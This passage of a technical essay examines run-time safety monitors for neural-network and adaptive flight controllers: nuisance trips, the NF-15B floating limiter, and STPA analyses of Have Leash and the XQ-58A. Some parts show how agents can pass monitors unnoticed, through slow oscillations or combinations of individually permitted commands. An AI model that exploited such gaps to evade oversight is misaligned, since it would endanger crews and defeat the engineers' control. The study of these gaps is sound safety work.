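A trip at 70 degrees is safe even if the pilot does nothing, because damping stops the roll once the autopilot disconnects. The model assumes that this happens immediately. If the autopilot holds full control towards the limit for half a second before the switch disconnects it, the same equations put the latest safe angle at about 63 degrees, even if the pilot then responds perfectly. In this case the half-second delay is worse than a pilot who never reacts, so a test team may gain more by speeding up the switch than by asking its safety pilot to be quicker.

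The half second was only for demonstration. Skoog and Hook also call it unrealistic to assume that roll is independent of the aircraft's other motions. They expect that when those motions are included, engineers will probably have no formula for the boundary and will need numerical methods.

In the other case study, Adaptive Aerospace Group proposed practical limits for its Cessna R182. The monitor would disconnect the autopilot beyond 30 degrees of bank, outside 0.75 to 1.25 g, or below 80 knots with the flaps up, which is 20 knots above the stall. It would also disconnect the autopilot if the aircraft was speeding up or slowing down fast enough to reach a speed limit within five seconds. An aircraft losing 4 knots a second would trigger this at 100 knots, and one losing 1 knot a second would trigger it at 85. The company says the five-second threshold needs more research, and it proposed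 all these limits before flying the monitor.

The limits suit an autopilot that flies gentle turns and climbs, with a pilot who may be looking at a chart when it disconnects. An agent under test at up to 4 g would trip them in almost every manoeuvre, which would make them useless. A test team therefore has to accept narrower margins and compensate for them with a faster monitor, an automatic fallback and a safety pilot who is ready to take over.

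NASA also tried the idea on a small drone. The researchers gave its autopilot unreliable position data and set the monitor to trip when the position jumped too far between updates. It tripped several times in each flight. Handovers became so routine that it was sometimes unclear who was flying. After experimenting with delayed alerts, the team concluded that the pilot needs a prompt, aggressive alert. These trips can't be used to estimate a nuisance rate, because the researchers deliberately made the data unreliable, but they show that frequent trips can create a hazard.

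### Why trips fire needlessly

Sensor noise is one cause of nuisance trips. Suppose that load factor readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 g, and the monitor takes 50 independent readings a second and trips at 4 g. While the aircraft holds a steady 3.8 g, only about one reading in 32,000 exceeds the trip value, but that still produces a nuisance trip about every ten minutes. At a steady 3.85 g, there are about four a minute.

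A persistence counter removes most nuisance trips by waiting until several readings in a row are over the limit. If the monitor waits for three, nuisance trips at 3.85 g fall from four a minute to about one in 2,000 hours. The two extra readings delay a trip by 0.04 seconds, during which a load factor rising by 4 g a second gains another 0.16 g. The improvement is so large only because the example assumes the errors are independent. Vibration can push several readings in the same direction, in which case the counter removes fewer nuisance trips.

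Gusts last longer than sensor noise. At an airspeed of 200 metres per second, an upward gust of 5 metres per second raises the angle of attack by about 1.4 degrees. On an aircraft that gains 1 g for every 3 degrees, that adds nearly half a g. To filter out a gust that lasts half a second, the counter would have to wait at least that long, and an agent that pulls hard could add 2 g in the meantime. Leaving more room between the agent's usual load factor and the trip value is usually better, even though it makes the test less demanding.

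Smoothing the measurements also delays a trip. A simple filter with a time constant of 0.1 seconds lags a steadily rising load factor by about 0.1 seconds, so when the load factor rises at 4 g per second, the filtered value is about 0.4 g too low. A trip set at 4 g would then fire at an actual load factor of about 4.4 g.

The monitor can recover some of this time by predicting the load factor, say 0.2 seconds ahead, and tripping on the prediction. A prediction from only the last two readings would be too noisy to use, because their errors of 0.05 g become an error of 3.5 g per second in the rate of change and about 0.7 g in the prediction. The monitor has to smooth the rate first, which again takes time. Alternatively, it can use the agent's command, which has no sensor noise and changes before the aircraft does. It can then respond to a 7 g command before the load factor starts to rise.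 If poorly designed, it will also trip on a 0.02-second spike in the command, which the aircraft would hardly have followed.

Voting between sensors deals with faults in a single sensor. With three load factor sensors, the monitor can use the middle reading, so a single sensor stuck at 9 g doesn't cause a trip, and a single sensor stuck at 1 g doesn't prevent one. The monitor may have to wait until a second sensor crosses the limit, but with good sensors this delay is short. With only two sensors there is no majority, so the computer needs another way to tell which is wrong. Deckert's *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis* describes an algorithm for this that NASA successfully tested in flight on an F-8.

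Voting doesn't work if the sensors fail together. *Evaluation of Sensor Failure Detection, Identification and Accommodation* (2014) points out that redundant airspeed sensors fly through the same weather, which can disable several at once. If two of three probes ice up and agree with each other, a vote will reject the good one. A research project at EASA is developing monitors for simultaneous, consistent failures of air data probes. It also tests them in scenarios without faults, since even a monitor that detects every failure is of little use if it also reports failures in healthy sensors.

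Caution about the fallback can cause nuisance trips even with perfect sensors. Suppose the team is confident of only 3.5 g in the pull-up and must allow for a delay of up to two seconds. For the 45-degree dive, the trip then has to come 760 metres above the floor instead of 540. If the pull-up nearly always reaches 4 g after one second, most trips in the extra 220 metres will be needless. Counters and filters don't help here. The team has to fly the recovery often enough to justify better figures, which let it lower the trip height without tripping too late to recover.

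### The price in flight time

The consequences of a trip depend partly on how the agent gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched designs, in which the fallback stays in control until some release condition is met, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the aircraft is back in the safe region. An unlatched trip interrupts the agent only briefly, but the agent may then head for the limit again. The layer can end up switching rapidly between the agent and the fallback, which wears out the actuators. After a trip on the X-62A, control passes to a human, so the crew has to set up the test point again.

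An illustrative calculation shows what this does to a flight. Suppose that trips come at random at a rate r, a test point takes a time T, and resetting after a trip takes a time R. The agent gets through the point without a trip with probability e^(−rT), so each completed point comes with e^(rT) − 1 trips on average. Trips come at rate r while the agent is flying, so the agent must have flown for (e^(rT) − 1)/r to collect that many. Adding the resets gives

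expected time per completed point = (e^(rT) − 1) × (1/r + R)

With invented but plausible values of T = 3 minutes and R = 4 minutes:

| Trips per minute | Trips per completed point | Minutes per completed point | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 20 |
| 0.03 | 0.09 | 3.5 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 4.9 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 1.46 | 10.7 | 6 |

At one trip every ten minutes, about the rate that sensor noise produced at 3.8 g, the team loses 40% of its test points. When trips are rare, the team loses the reset time plus about half a test point per trip, or 5.5 minutes here. The lost time grows much faster when trips are frequent, because the agent often trips again while repeating the test point.

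Trips delay long test points most. At 0.3 trips a minute, a ten-minute point would take well over two hours on average, so the crew might never finish it in one flight. A one-minute point would take 2.6 minutes on average. Splitting a long manoeuvre into short pieces therefore saves time, as long as the team doesn't need to see the whole manoeuvre at once.

The model counts an interrupted point as worthless, but the two minutes before a trip may be good data, and the team can learn from the trip that the agent flies too close to a limit or that the limit is wrong. The model also treats trips as random, although an agent that trips in the third turn of a manoeuvre may well trip there every time, in which case repeating the point will never complete it. Trips are also more common in demanding manoeuvres, so the team probably loses the points it most wanted. Finally, r includes necessary trips,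 and a team that eliminates those to save flight time may lose the aircraft.

### Missed trips against needless ones

Moving a trip closer to the limit reduces nuisance trips but makes missed trips more likely, and moving it away does the reverse. The right balance depends on the system. Hobbs and colleagues compare a lift door with automatic ground collision avoidance. The door should almost never miss a person in its way, but it can be allowed to reopen needlessly now and then. The designers of the collision avoidance system had to keep needless manoeuvres very rare.

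If a missed trip costs C and a nuisance trip costs c, the monitor should trip when the probability p of a violation satisfies

p × C > (1 − p) × c

If a missed trip is 10,000 times as harmful as a needless one, the system should therefore trip when the probability that a trip is needed reaches about one in 10,000. Almost every trip could then be needless and the threshold would still be right. That probability is hard to estimate. *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that uses precomputed probabilities of each state becoming unsafe within a set time, and weights them by its uncertainty about the current state. The paper tests the monitor on simulated water tanks. The monitor's probabilities can only be as good as its state estimate and its model of the system, and neither is likely to be accurate to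 one in 10,000 for a fighter with a new agent.

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, had a computer learn the balance instead. An ordinary autopilot, which they treat as a black box, flies a simulated six-rotor drone along a planned path inside a box-shaped region of permitted airspace. The fallback stops the rotors and opens a parachute, which ends the mission. The trigger loses 1 point if the drone leaves the region and α points if it opens the parachute. If the parachute always kept the drone in the region, the best rule would be to open it when the chance of leaving without it exceeded α. Varying α produced triggers ranging from cautious to tolerant.

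Training nearly failed at the start because the parachute opened in every episode of the first experiments, so the trigger could not learn what a successful mission was worth. A learning algorithm normally tries random actions to see what they do, but an episode has hundreds or thousands of steps, and one random choice is enough to open the parachute for good. Even if the algorithm opened it at random on only one step in 200, it would complete a 500-step flight about 8% of the time. The researchers solved this by first training the trigger on flights controlled by a simple hand-made one, which opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge of the box.

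They then compared the learned trigger with the hand-made one in random winds strong enough to push the drone out of the box in about a quarter of flights without protection. They tested each trigger and an unprotected drone in the same winds. The unprotected runs show which flights needed the parachute, which a team can't learn from a real flight once the trip has fired. The learned trigger did consistently better across the settings they tried. They present the comparison as a curve and don't state how many needless deployments the learned trigger avoided.

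The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the hand-made trigger was weak. It did not account for speed or wind, just as the fixed 540-metre margin does not account for the dive angle. A trigger that calculated the drone's drift from its speed and the wind might have closed much of the gap without any learning. The tests also covered only one simple, simulated mission with four waypoints.

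Ancel (2022) states the usual principle that a monitor should be simpler than the system it watches and less likely to fail. A learned trigger could bring back the problem that the monitor was supposed to solve, so Lazarus and colleagues ruled out a neural network. Their trigger compares two weighted sums of nine quantities, mainly the distances to the edges of the box, the drone's speed and the wind. An engineer can read the weights and see, for example, that the trigger fires earlier when the drone is moving quickly towards an edge.

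This makes the trigger easy to inspect, but the weights came from a simulator, and nobody has proved that they keep the drone in the box. Lazarus and colleagues leave analyzing the trigger and the aircraft together to later work. The scoring also deliberately permits some departures from the box if avoiding them would mean losing too many missions. That may be tolerable for a small drone over a field, but hardly for a crewed aircraft that must stay above an altitude floor.

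Where engineers can calculate the recoverable set, they would have to keep a trip at its edge even if they added a learned trigger. The learned trigger could then only fire earlier, which adds needless trips. It would be more useful where nobody can calculate the set, but there the team has no independent boundary to check it against.

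## Fault injection on a neural-network F-15

Fault injection means deliberately causing faults in a system, in simulation or on hardware, to see how its protection responds. In the 2000s NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California used it to prepare a neural network for flight on an F-15. The engineers concluded from the simulated faults that ordinary safety trips were not enough. The aircraft, the NF-15B, was a heavily modified early F-15 with extra control surfaces called canards ahead of the wing and no mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces.

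The Intelligent Flight Control System programme aimed to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. FlightGlobal reports that an early version made 15 flights in four weeks and re-estimated the aircraft's characteristics six times a second. The second generation flew in 2006. When the aircraft failed to respond as it should, the network changed its commands until the error shrank, without identifying what had broken.

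### A network that learned in flight

A conventional control law worked out how far to move the surfaces to produce the motion that the pilot asked for. The network added a correction to the pitch, roll and yaw accelerations that this law commanded. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, describes the correction as essentially a sum of inputs, such as angle of attack and the error in pitch rate, each multiplied by a weight. A learning rule adjusted every weight w 80 times a second, according to

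dw/dt = −G (e b + L |e| w)

where e measures the error in the aircraft's response, b is the input that the weight multiplies, and G sets the speed of learning. The term with L pulls the weight back towards zero, so that it cannot grow too easily. The network ignored errors inside a dead zone, which the engineers set at 120% of the errors that a healthy simulated aircraft produced in fairly aggressive manoeuvres. They also put fixed limits on the weights.

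The pitch network had only seven weights, far fewer than the agents that fly the X-62A. Unlike those agents, which finish their training on the ground, it kept changing in flight. The team could test the learning rule beforehand, but not every set of weights that a flight might produce.

The team simulated damage in flight to give the network something to correct. The flight control computers either froze one stabilator or changed how the canards responded to angle of attack, which made the aircraft less stable. The stabilators, which are the moving horizontal tail surfaces, supply most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. With one frozen, a pitch command produced half the usual pitching effect and also rolled the aircraft.

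### One research computer, four flight control channels

The network ran on a single research computer with no backup. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) explains that this simplified the hardware and software but added risk. The aircraft's own flight control system had four redundant channels, and *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes) reports that the limits and safety monitors were in that system. The monitors would keep running if the research computer failed.

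The engineers thought the likely worst case was a hardover from the research computer, because it might overload the aircraft's structure. When a monitor tripped, the flight control computers disengaged the network and returned to the conventional control laws without waiting for the pilot to react.

The first monitor was a set of safety trips. The pilot could choose between two envelopes:

| Quantity | Narrow envelope | Wide envelope |
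|---|---|---|
| Normal acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
| Lateral acceleration | ±0.5 g | ±1 g |
| Roll rate | ±75° per second | ±300° per second |
| Bank angle | ±90° | ±180° |

Normal acceleration is close to the load factor discussed in earlier sections. Both envelopes limited angle of attack to −4 to 12 degrees, speed to Mach 0.55 to 0.95, and altitude to 15,000 to 35,000 feet.

The pilots also required that, if the network disengaged in trimmed flight, normal acceleration change by no more than 2 g and lateral acceleration by no more than 0.5 g. Starting from 1 g, normal acceleration therefore had to stay between −1 and 3 g throughout the disengagement.

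### The hardover that peaked at 10.5 g

Larson and colleagues simulated a hardover in the nose-up direction. The trip fired at 6 g and disengaged the network, but the aircraft's momentum carried it on to about 10.5 g. (The text of the paper gives the trip value as 6 g, while its table of limits has 5 g for the wide envelope. The authors do not explain the difference.)

Moving the trip further from the limit, the usual remedy for an overshoot, could not have fixed this. With an overshoot of 4.5 g, the trip would have to fire at −1.5 g to hold the peak to the pilots' 3 g. The overshoot would probably be smaller at a lower setting, because the nose would be rising more slowly when the trip fired. But even an overshoot of 2 g would put the trip at 1 g, where it would fire in level flight.

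During a roll hardover, the lateral acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor never tripped, yet Larson and colleagues judged the response unacceptable. Under the wide-envelope limits in the table, for example, a lateral acceleration of 0.8 g would violate the pilots' requirement without reaching the monitor's 1 g limit.

The trip fired too late in one simulation and never fired in the other, so the engineers needed a monitor that acted on the network's commands. But a simple cap on those commands would have defeated the purpose of the flights, because the network may need to make large corrections to compensate for a frozen stabilator.

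### How the floating limiter worked

Their answer was the floating limiter, which allows a large correction as long as it builds up slowly. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, describe an early version that they developed at West Virginia University. In the version that flew, the limiter worked as follows:

1. It placed a window around each of the network's commands. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the actuators could follow.
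2. The window tried to stay centred on the command, but could only drift at a set rate.
3. If the command ran in one direction faster than the window could follow, it reached the edge. The limiter then passed on the value at the edge instead.
4. At that moment the limiter told the network to stop learning and started a persistence counter.
5. If the command came back inside the window before the counter ran out, the network carried on. Otherwise the limiter disengaged it.
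6. Fixed outer limits disengaged the network if a command grew too large, however slowly it got there.

A clipped correction leaves an error that the network cannot remove. Without the signal to stop learning, the weights would keep growing for as long as the clipping lasted.

Napolitano and colleagues express the movement of the window as a short rule. At each time step, the upper edge is the lower of

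- the current command plus Δ
- the previous upper edge plus R × dt

where Δ is the room allowed on one side of the command, R is the drift rate and dt is the length of the step. The lower edge follows the same rule in reverse.

Larson and colleagues list the constants for the NF-15B. In pitch, Δ was 52 degrees per second squared, the initial drift rate was 1 degree per second cubed, and the counter ran for a tenth of a second. Suppose a fault drives the network's pitch correction from zero to 250 degrees per second squared. The limiter passes on only 52 and disengages the network a tenth of a second later, when the edge has hardly moved. If the aircraft follows the command exactly, its pitch rate has increased by about 5 degrees per second by then, compared with 25 without the clipping.

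In the simulations where the ordinary trips had failed, the floating limiter held the excursion to about 2.3 g. If that figure is the peak reached from level flight at 1 g, the change was 1.3 g, well within the pilots' 2 g limit. The floating limiter combined a command limiter with a trip, and clipping the commands reduced the harm done while the persistence counter ran.

The university's first design considered 36 signals derived from the tracking errors and the network, including the sum of the network's weights and how fast the weights were changing. None of the signals proved redundant in simulation. For example, the monitor on the network's output detected one failure that the monitor on the sum of its weights missed, and the reverse happened with another failure. NASA wanted a simpler scheme that would be easier to validate, so the university cut the list to six signals. Napolitano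 and colleagues note that using more signals can shorten the time to detect a fault, and that tighter settings on fewer signals can also do this, but with more false alarms.

### A hardover every half second

A hardover in level flight is a fairly mild test because the structure is carrying only 1 g when the fault arrives, much less than in a 4 g turn. Larson and colleagues therefore simulated the manoeuvres planned for checking structural loads: full rolls with half stick, turns that tighten to 4 g, and rapid roll reversals at 3 g. They ran each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting the hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs.

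A structural model calculated the loads during each run. The team compared them with the design limit load, the largest load the structure should have to carry in service. If a hardover took the load on any part of the aircraft above 80% of that limit, the team would not fly that test condition without further analysis. The remaining 20% allowed for errors in the loads model and uncertainty about the network.

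Two of the simulations, both starting from level flight with damage already inserted, show how much depended on the limiter:

| Damage before the hardover | Peak with limiter | Peak without limiter | Forward fuselage load without limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canard response reversed and halved | 2.5 g | 11 g | Over 200% of design limit |
| Stabilator frozen at its trim position | 2.5 g | 8.5 g | Over 150% of design limit |

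With the limiter, the fuselage loads stayed well below the 80% cut-off in both cases. These are strong results for this fault, but they depend on the simulated aircraft behaving like the real one. Larson and colleagues replayed recorded pilot inputs from a flight with a frozen stabilator and found that the simulation matched the aircraft's motion very well. The canard failures were less severe in flight than the simulation had predicted, and neither comparison involved a real hardover.

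### When the limiter was "too efficient"

In a few of the load runs, the limiter disengaged the network within a few time steps of engagement or partway through the manoeuvre. Larson and colleagues call the limiter "too efficient" in these cases. These runs involved the largest simulated failures, where the network had the most to correct, and the pitch limiter usually caused the disengagement.

Limits are hard to set because a healthy aircraft and a damaged one need different ones. Before any damage, the network should be doing almost nothing, so any large correction is suspicious. Just after a stabilator freezes, the network should produce a large, rapid correction. Once the aircraft has settled, it may still need substantial corrections to manoeuvre.

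The engineers gave the limiter a separate drift rate for each of these stages. For a stabilator frozen at its trim position, they were:

| Stage | Roll drift rate (degrees/s³) | Pitch drift rate (degrees/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 1 | 1 |
| First 3 seconds after it | 150 | 50 |
| From then on | 500 | 90 |

In the last stage, the engineers kept nearly all of the pre-failure protection against sudden faults but gave up much of the protection against gradual ones. During the same pitch hardover to 250 degrees per second squared, the edge drifts only from 52 to 61 in the tenth of a second before disengagement. A gradual fault might instead make the pitch correction grow steadily by 100 degrees per second squared every second. Before the failure, the correction would reach the edge after about half a second, at a value of 53. In the last stage, the edge moves away almost as fast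 as the correction grows, so the correction would hit the outer limit of 300 first, after three seconds.

The team tuned the constants in the simulator until the limiter met the pilots' two requirements and the 80% load limit. The drift rates could vary with the axis, the type of failure and its size because the team inserted the failures itself and knew when each one began. That information would not be available on an airliner with a jammed tail surface. The limiter's settings therefore depended on a description of the damage, which the network had been designed not to need.

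To address the remaining cases in which the limiter tripped too readily, the engineers replaced the simulation's scripted stick movements with recordings of a human pilot. The nuisance trips stopped because the pilot compensated for the reduced stability and avoided setting off oscillations. The change was reasonable if the scripts were unrealistic, but it meant that avoiding nuisance trips now depended partly on how the pilot flew.

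### The structural-load monitor that stayed on the ground

Limits on acceleration protect a structure indirectly. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues explain in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* why this protection was particularly indirect on this aircraft. With the left stabilator frozen 4 degrees from trim, the right one had to deflect 3 degrees further to balance the aircraft in pitch, and each aileron moved by more than 5 degrees to stop it rolling. Such combinations can put high loads on one part of the aircraft even at an unremarkable load factor.

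NASA tried to run the loads model in the flight control computer as a safety monitor. The model used the aircraft's motion and control inputs to estimate 45 loads at 20 places on the structure, but it needed more memory than the processor had. The team instead used it to predict loads before each flight and monitor them from the control room, and flew only in conditions where the predicted worst-case load was at most 70% of the design limit.

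Bomben and colleagues concluded that more memory would not have solved the problem. The team had to keep adjusting the model's limits as it compared predictions with flight measurements. If the model had been on board, each adjustment would have required changing and retesting flight-critical software. They still considered an onboard loads model ideal for a truly robust adaptive system, but thought the available ones were too complex and unreliable. The floating limiter did not model structural loads, so it was much easier to keep correct.

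### Disengagements in flight

The 2006 flights progressed from the mildest simulated failures to larger ones. Before asking pilots to judge how well the aircraft flew, the team had them deliberately disengage the system, first in level flight and then during 3 g turns, rolls and roll reversals. All the resulting jolts were benign. Structural loads mostly stayed below 70% of the design limit, with a few readings up to 84% on the ailerons. High loads were less dangerous there than on the stabilators because the aileron actuators would give way before the structure broke, a protection the stabilators lacked.

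According to Bomben and colleagues, the floating limiter caused no nuisance trips with normal piloting and disengaged the system a few times when the pilots flew aggressively. They don't give the exact number or the flight time, so readers can't calculate a rate. They also report no real hardover in flight. The flights therefore tested whether the limiter would disengage a working network unnecessarily. The evidence that it would stop a faulty network came from simulation.

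The possibility of a disengagement also limited which tests the team could fly. In the formation task, the NF-15B flew two aircraft widths from its leader, further out than normal, in case an unexpected disengagement threw it sideways. The team ruled out simulated failures larger than 4 degrees because returning to the conventional control laws would have jolted the aircraft too much. Setting up the network with a simulated failure could take 14 switch and button presses, which the control room checked one by one, so even rare trips were a nuisance to recover from.

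### The problems that nobody injected

Fault injection can show precisely how an aircraft responds to a fault that somebody has thought of. The hardover runs showed what the aircraft would do if the research computer sent an extreme command at each of 40 moments in a manoeuvre. They could not show how often that would happen or what else the network might do, and the trouble in flight on the NF-15B came from a network that was working as programmed.

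With a frozen stabilator and the network engaged, one of the two pilots experienced pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's mistimed corrections sustain the oscillation. On the Cooper-Harper handling scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst, he rated the aircraft 7 in roll for precise formation flying at two of the three stabilator settings. With the network off, he had given it overall ratings of 4 and 3 at those settings.

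Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to a pitch weight that fed roll motion into the pitch command. When they set it to zero in a model of the aircraft, the roll response looked normal. They also found that a larger value of one of the roll weights would have fixed the problem. The network never learned that value because the roll errors during the oscillation stayed inside the dead zone, which the engineers had added to stop the network from learning too much from small errors.

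The floating limiter was poorly suited to catching this kind of behaviour because it was designed to let fast changes through unless they persisted in one direction. In roll, the window allowed 200 degrees per second squared on each side. A roll correction that swung between plus and minus 80 degrees per second squared, completing about two cycles every three seconds, would stay inside it. If the aircraft followed the correction exactly, it would roll at up to 20 degrees per second in alternating directions, which is well within the roll-rate limits of both envelopes, so the pilot would notice the oscillation long before any monitor detected it.

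Bosworth found a slower problem in the flights with altered canards. The network helped a good deal at first. In one of the most severe cases it raised the phase margin, a measure of how much extra delay a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, from 17 to 46 degrees. But when the pilot repeated a test that involved moving the stick back and forth at increasing frequency, the network's weights kept changing, which made the controller respond more and more strongly to errors. Bosworth warned that this could eventually make the controller interact with vibrations of the airframe. The change built up over several manoeuvres, rather than in a fraction of a second like a hardover, and the network had no measurement of the shrinking margin.

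Burken, Hanson and colleagues explain in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* how the design encouraged such growth. Signals took four or five time steps (about 50 to 60 milliseconds) to pass between the network and the flight control computer. The delay made the aircraft appear to lag behind the pilot's commands, and the network responded by increasing a weight. One of the network's inputs was also closely related to the error that drove the learning, so the weight tended to grow in only one direction. Eventually the correction became strong enough to cause oscillations, which produced more error and made the weight grow faster.

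The team removed that input and simplified the dead zones for a later version of the network. Burken and colleagues report that, with a frozen stabilator, the aircraft flew significantly better with this version than with either the earlier network or the control law alone. The network had so few weights that the engineers could trace the misbehaviour to individual inputs and correct it. This would be much harder with an agent that had many thousands of weights.

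## Hazard analysis before flight

The oscillation on the NF-15B arose while every component worked as designed, so a team that tests only simulated component failures will not find such a problem. System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems on paper. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) based it on the view that an accident is a failure of control, which can happen without any component failing. Civil aviation authorities have jointly evaluated STPA in a project sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration, and two teams have applied it to aircraft flown by neural networks.

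John Thomas, also of MIT, teaches the method with the example of a Learjet 60 that crashed in South Carolina in 2008. A tyre exploded during take-off and damaged the sensors on the landing gear. The false sensor data led the computer to treat the aircraft as airborne, so it ignored the pilots' commands for reverse thrust and increased thrust instead. Thomas notes that the accident had many causes, but that the control system "operated exactly as designed".

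### From control loops to unsafe actions

The analysis has four steps, which McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, describe for a remotely piloted model of an Airbus A320. The team

1. lists the losses it wants to prevent, and the hazards (states of the system) that could lead to them
2. draws the control loops, showing who or what commands each part and what information comes back
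3. asks of each command how it could cause a hazard
4. works out why somebody or something might give that command.

Drawing the loops can be useful in itself. McCafferty and Bumgardner's team assumed that a box called the "Datalink Management Unit" controlled something until the design engineers explained that it was only a network switch. Several of the team's other assumptions about the aircraft were also wrong.

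In the third step, the team considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the command that disables a learned agent, they might look like this:

| How the command goes wrong | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent dives towards the altitude floor and no trip fires | The aircraft goes through the floor |
| It comes in the wrong situation | A trip fires while the agent is turning away from a chase aircraft, and the fallback controller levels the wings | The aircraft stops turning away and may collide |
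| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The switch cuts off the agent before the fallback controller is ready | For a moment, nothing is flying the aircraft |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The monitor returns control as soon as the aircraft is back inside its limits | The agent heads for the limit again |

Disabling the agent is safe only if the fallback controller can handle the situation at handover. The second row matters because engineers tend to think of disabling the agent as the safe choice.

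In the fourth step, analysts look for causes. A trip might come too late in a dive because the altitude reading is old, because the trip height does not vary with the dive angle, or because a remote pilot's command takes time to cross the radio link. Each cause needs a different remedy, and only the first involves faulty data.

### Have Leash: a filter inside the trips

The Air Force Research Laboratory's 2022 study of Have Leash, a hypothetical formation-flight test, was the first to apply STPA to a neural network with run time assurance. Hobbs and colleagues did the analysis before anyone had built the system, so they could still change its design.

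In Have Leash, the network's commands pass through the collision-avoidance and geofence filter to a selector, which also receives the safety pilot's commands. The aircraft's own safety trips can switch the selector to the pilot's commands, which cuts off both the network and the filter.

The researchers listed six hazards. One is that the aircraft doesn't carry out the planned operations, so a needless disengagement counts as an unsafe action even if nobody is in danger. These are some of the entries that concern the protection:

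| Part | Unsafe action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Sends a command that breaks a trip limit | The aircraft is in a condition that the filter's designers did not allow for | Keep the filter's manoeuvres within the trip limits |
| Filter | Corrects the network too late | The calculation overruns its time step | Finish within part of the time step |
| Selector | Passes on an unsafe command | A fault in the switching | Default to the safety pilot |
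| Trips | Disengage the network when no limit has been broken | Noise while the aircraft is close to a limit | Train the network, and design the filter, to stay within the limits despite noise |
| Trips | Act too late or not at all | A fault in the monitor | Tell the pilot about the fault, and default to pilot control |

The filter must stay within the trip limits for safety as well as to save flight time. Suppose the network has the aircraft closing on the leader at 20 metres per second from 100 metres away, and the filter starts a 4.2 g turn to avoid the leader. A trip at 4 g would switch off the filter halfway through the turn and leave the pilot less than five seconds to avoid a collision. The filter must also work everywhere the trips allow the aircraft to fly, or in some conditions the network will be engaged without collision protection.

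The study addresses nuisance trips caused by noise by changing the network and the filter, and leaves the monitor unchanged. This keeps the monitor simple but makes the test less demanding.

The tables have no entry for a filter or trip that acts for too long, though one requirement could cause a similar problem. If the network stops sending commands, the filter must use the last one it received. If that command was a roll rate of 60 degrees a second, meant to last a fraction of a second, the aircraft would be upside down after three seconds. The filter would intervene only if the roll threatened to cause a collision or take the aircraft out of its airspace.

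Several entries concern switching the protection on. The proof that a monitor keeps an aircraft in its recoverable set assumes that the aircraft starts there. If an engineer turns the filter off in flight and turns it back on when the aircraft is already too close to the leader, the filter may have no safe command to send. The study therefore requires the crew's interface to check for this and warn the crew before they turn the filter back on. At the start of a test point, the interface must also check that the aircraft is far enough from the leader and the geofence for the filter to work.

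Handing control to the pilot after a fault makes sense only if the pilot is still able to fly. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a network could stay within every limit and still put enough physical stress on the pilot to impair their reactions. They require pilots who suspect this is happening to end the test early. Pilots can also take over too early, which wastes the test point, so the team must brief the limits of the filter and the trips before every test.

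### The XQ-58A and its three groups of safeguards

Machine-learning agents first flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, on 25 July 2023, on a three-hour sortie in the Eglin test range in Florida, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. The agents learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, and commanded load factor, roll rate and throttle. A pilot on the ground served as the safety pilot.

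The test team applied STPA before the flight. Bowers and Thomas, in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, present the results. (Bowers was in the squadron that tested the drone.) The work took three sessions with a total of 11 days, including training. The team treated the agent as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the safeguards could handle it. They came in three groups:

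- **Aircraft mechanisms.** Safety trips in the drone's flight computer disabled the agent if it exceeded speed or altitude limits. Command limiters clipped each of its commands to a minimum and maximum.
- **Agent mechanisms.** The agents had trained to stay within the limits. They also had their own trips, with which an agent disabled itself if it exceeded a limit.
- **Test procedures.** The remote pilot could disable the agent at any time, and had to do so if the aircraft exceeded any of the agreed abort limits. The team was briefed on unsafe things that the agent might do.

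When the flight computer took over, an automatic manoeuvre brought roll and pitch to zero, stabilised the drone at its current speed and gave control to the remote pilot.

Both sets of trips could fail from the same cause, because in the team's diagram the agent gets its data on the aircraft's state and limits from the flight computer. The agent's training doesn't help either if the agent itself has gone wrong.

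The analysis found three weaknesses in these safeguards. Bowers and Thomas describe the weaknesses in general terms, so the command sequences and numbers used to explain them here are invented.

### Commands that are safe only one at a time

The command limiters checked the size of each command separately. They did not prevent dangerous combinations of commands or account for earlier commands.

The aircraft described earlier stalls at 240 knots in a 4 g turn. Suppose its limiters allow up to 4 g and any throttle setting, and a trip disables the agent below 180 knots. If the agent closes the throttle at 300 knots and holds a 4 g turn, both commands are within their limits, but the aircraft loses speed and stalls well before the trip fires. Only a separate limit on angle of attack, or a combined check on speed and load factor, would prevent this.

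Roll and load factor can also be dangerous in combination. If the roll limit is 90 degrees a second, the agent can roll the aircraft to 135 degrees of bank in a second and a half and then pull 4 g. At 200 metres per second, the aircraft will be in a dive of about 30 degrees three seconds later. Rolling the wings level takes another second and a half and loses about 150 metres of height, and the pull-up that follows loses about 180 more. An altitude trip can still save the aircraft, but only if the team allowed for the roll when it set the trip height.

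Earlier commands matter because an oscillation can build up from commands that are all acceptable. Suppose the agent sends these roll rates, in degrees per second, for one second each:

10, −15, 22, −34, 51, −76

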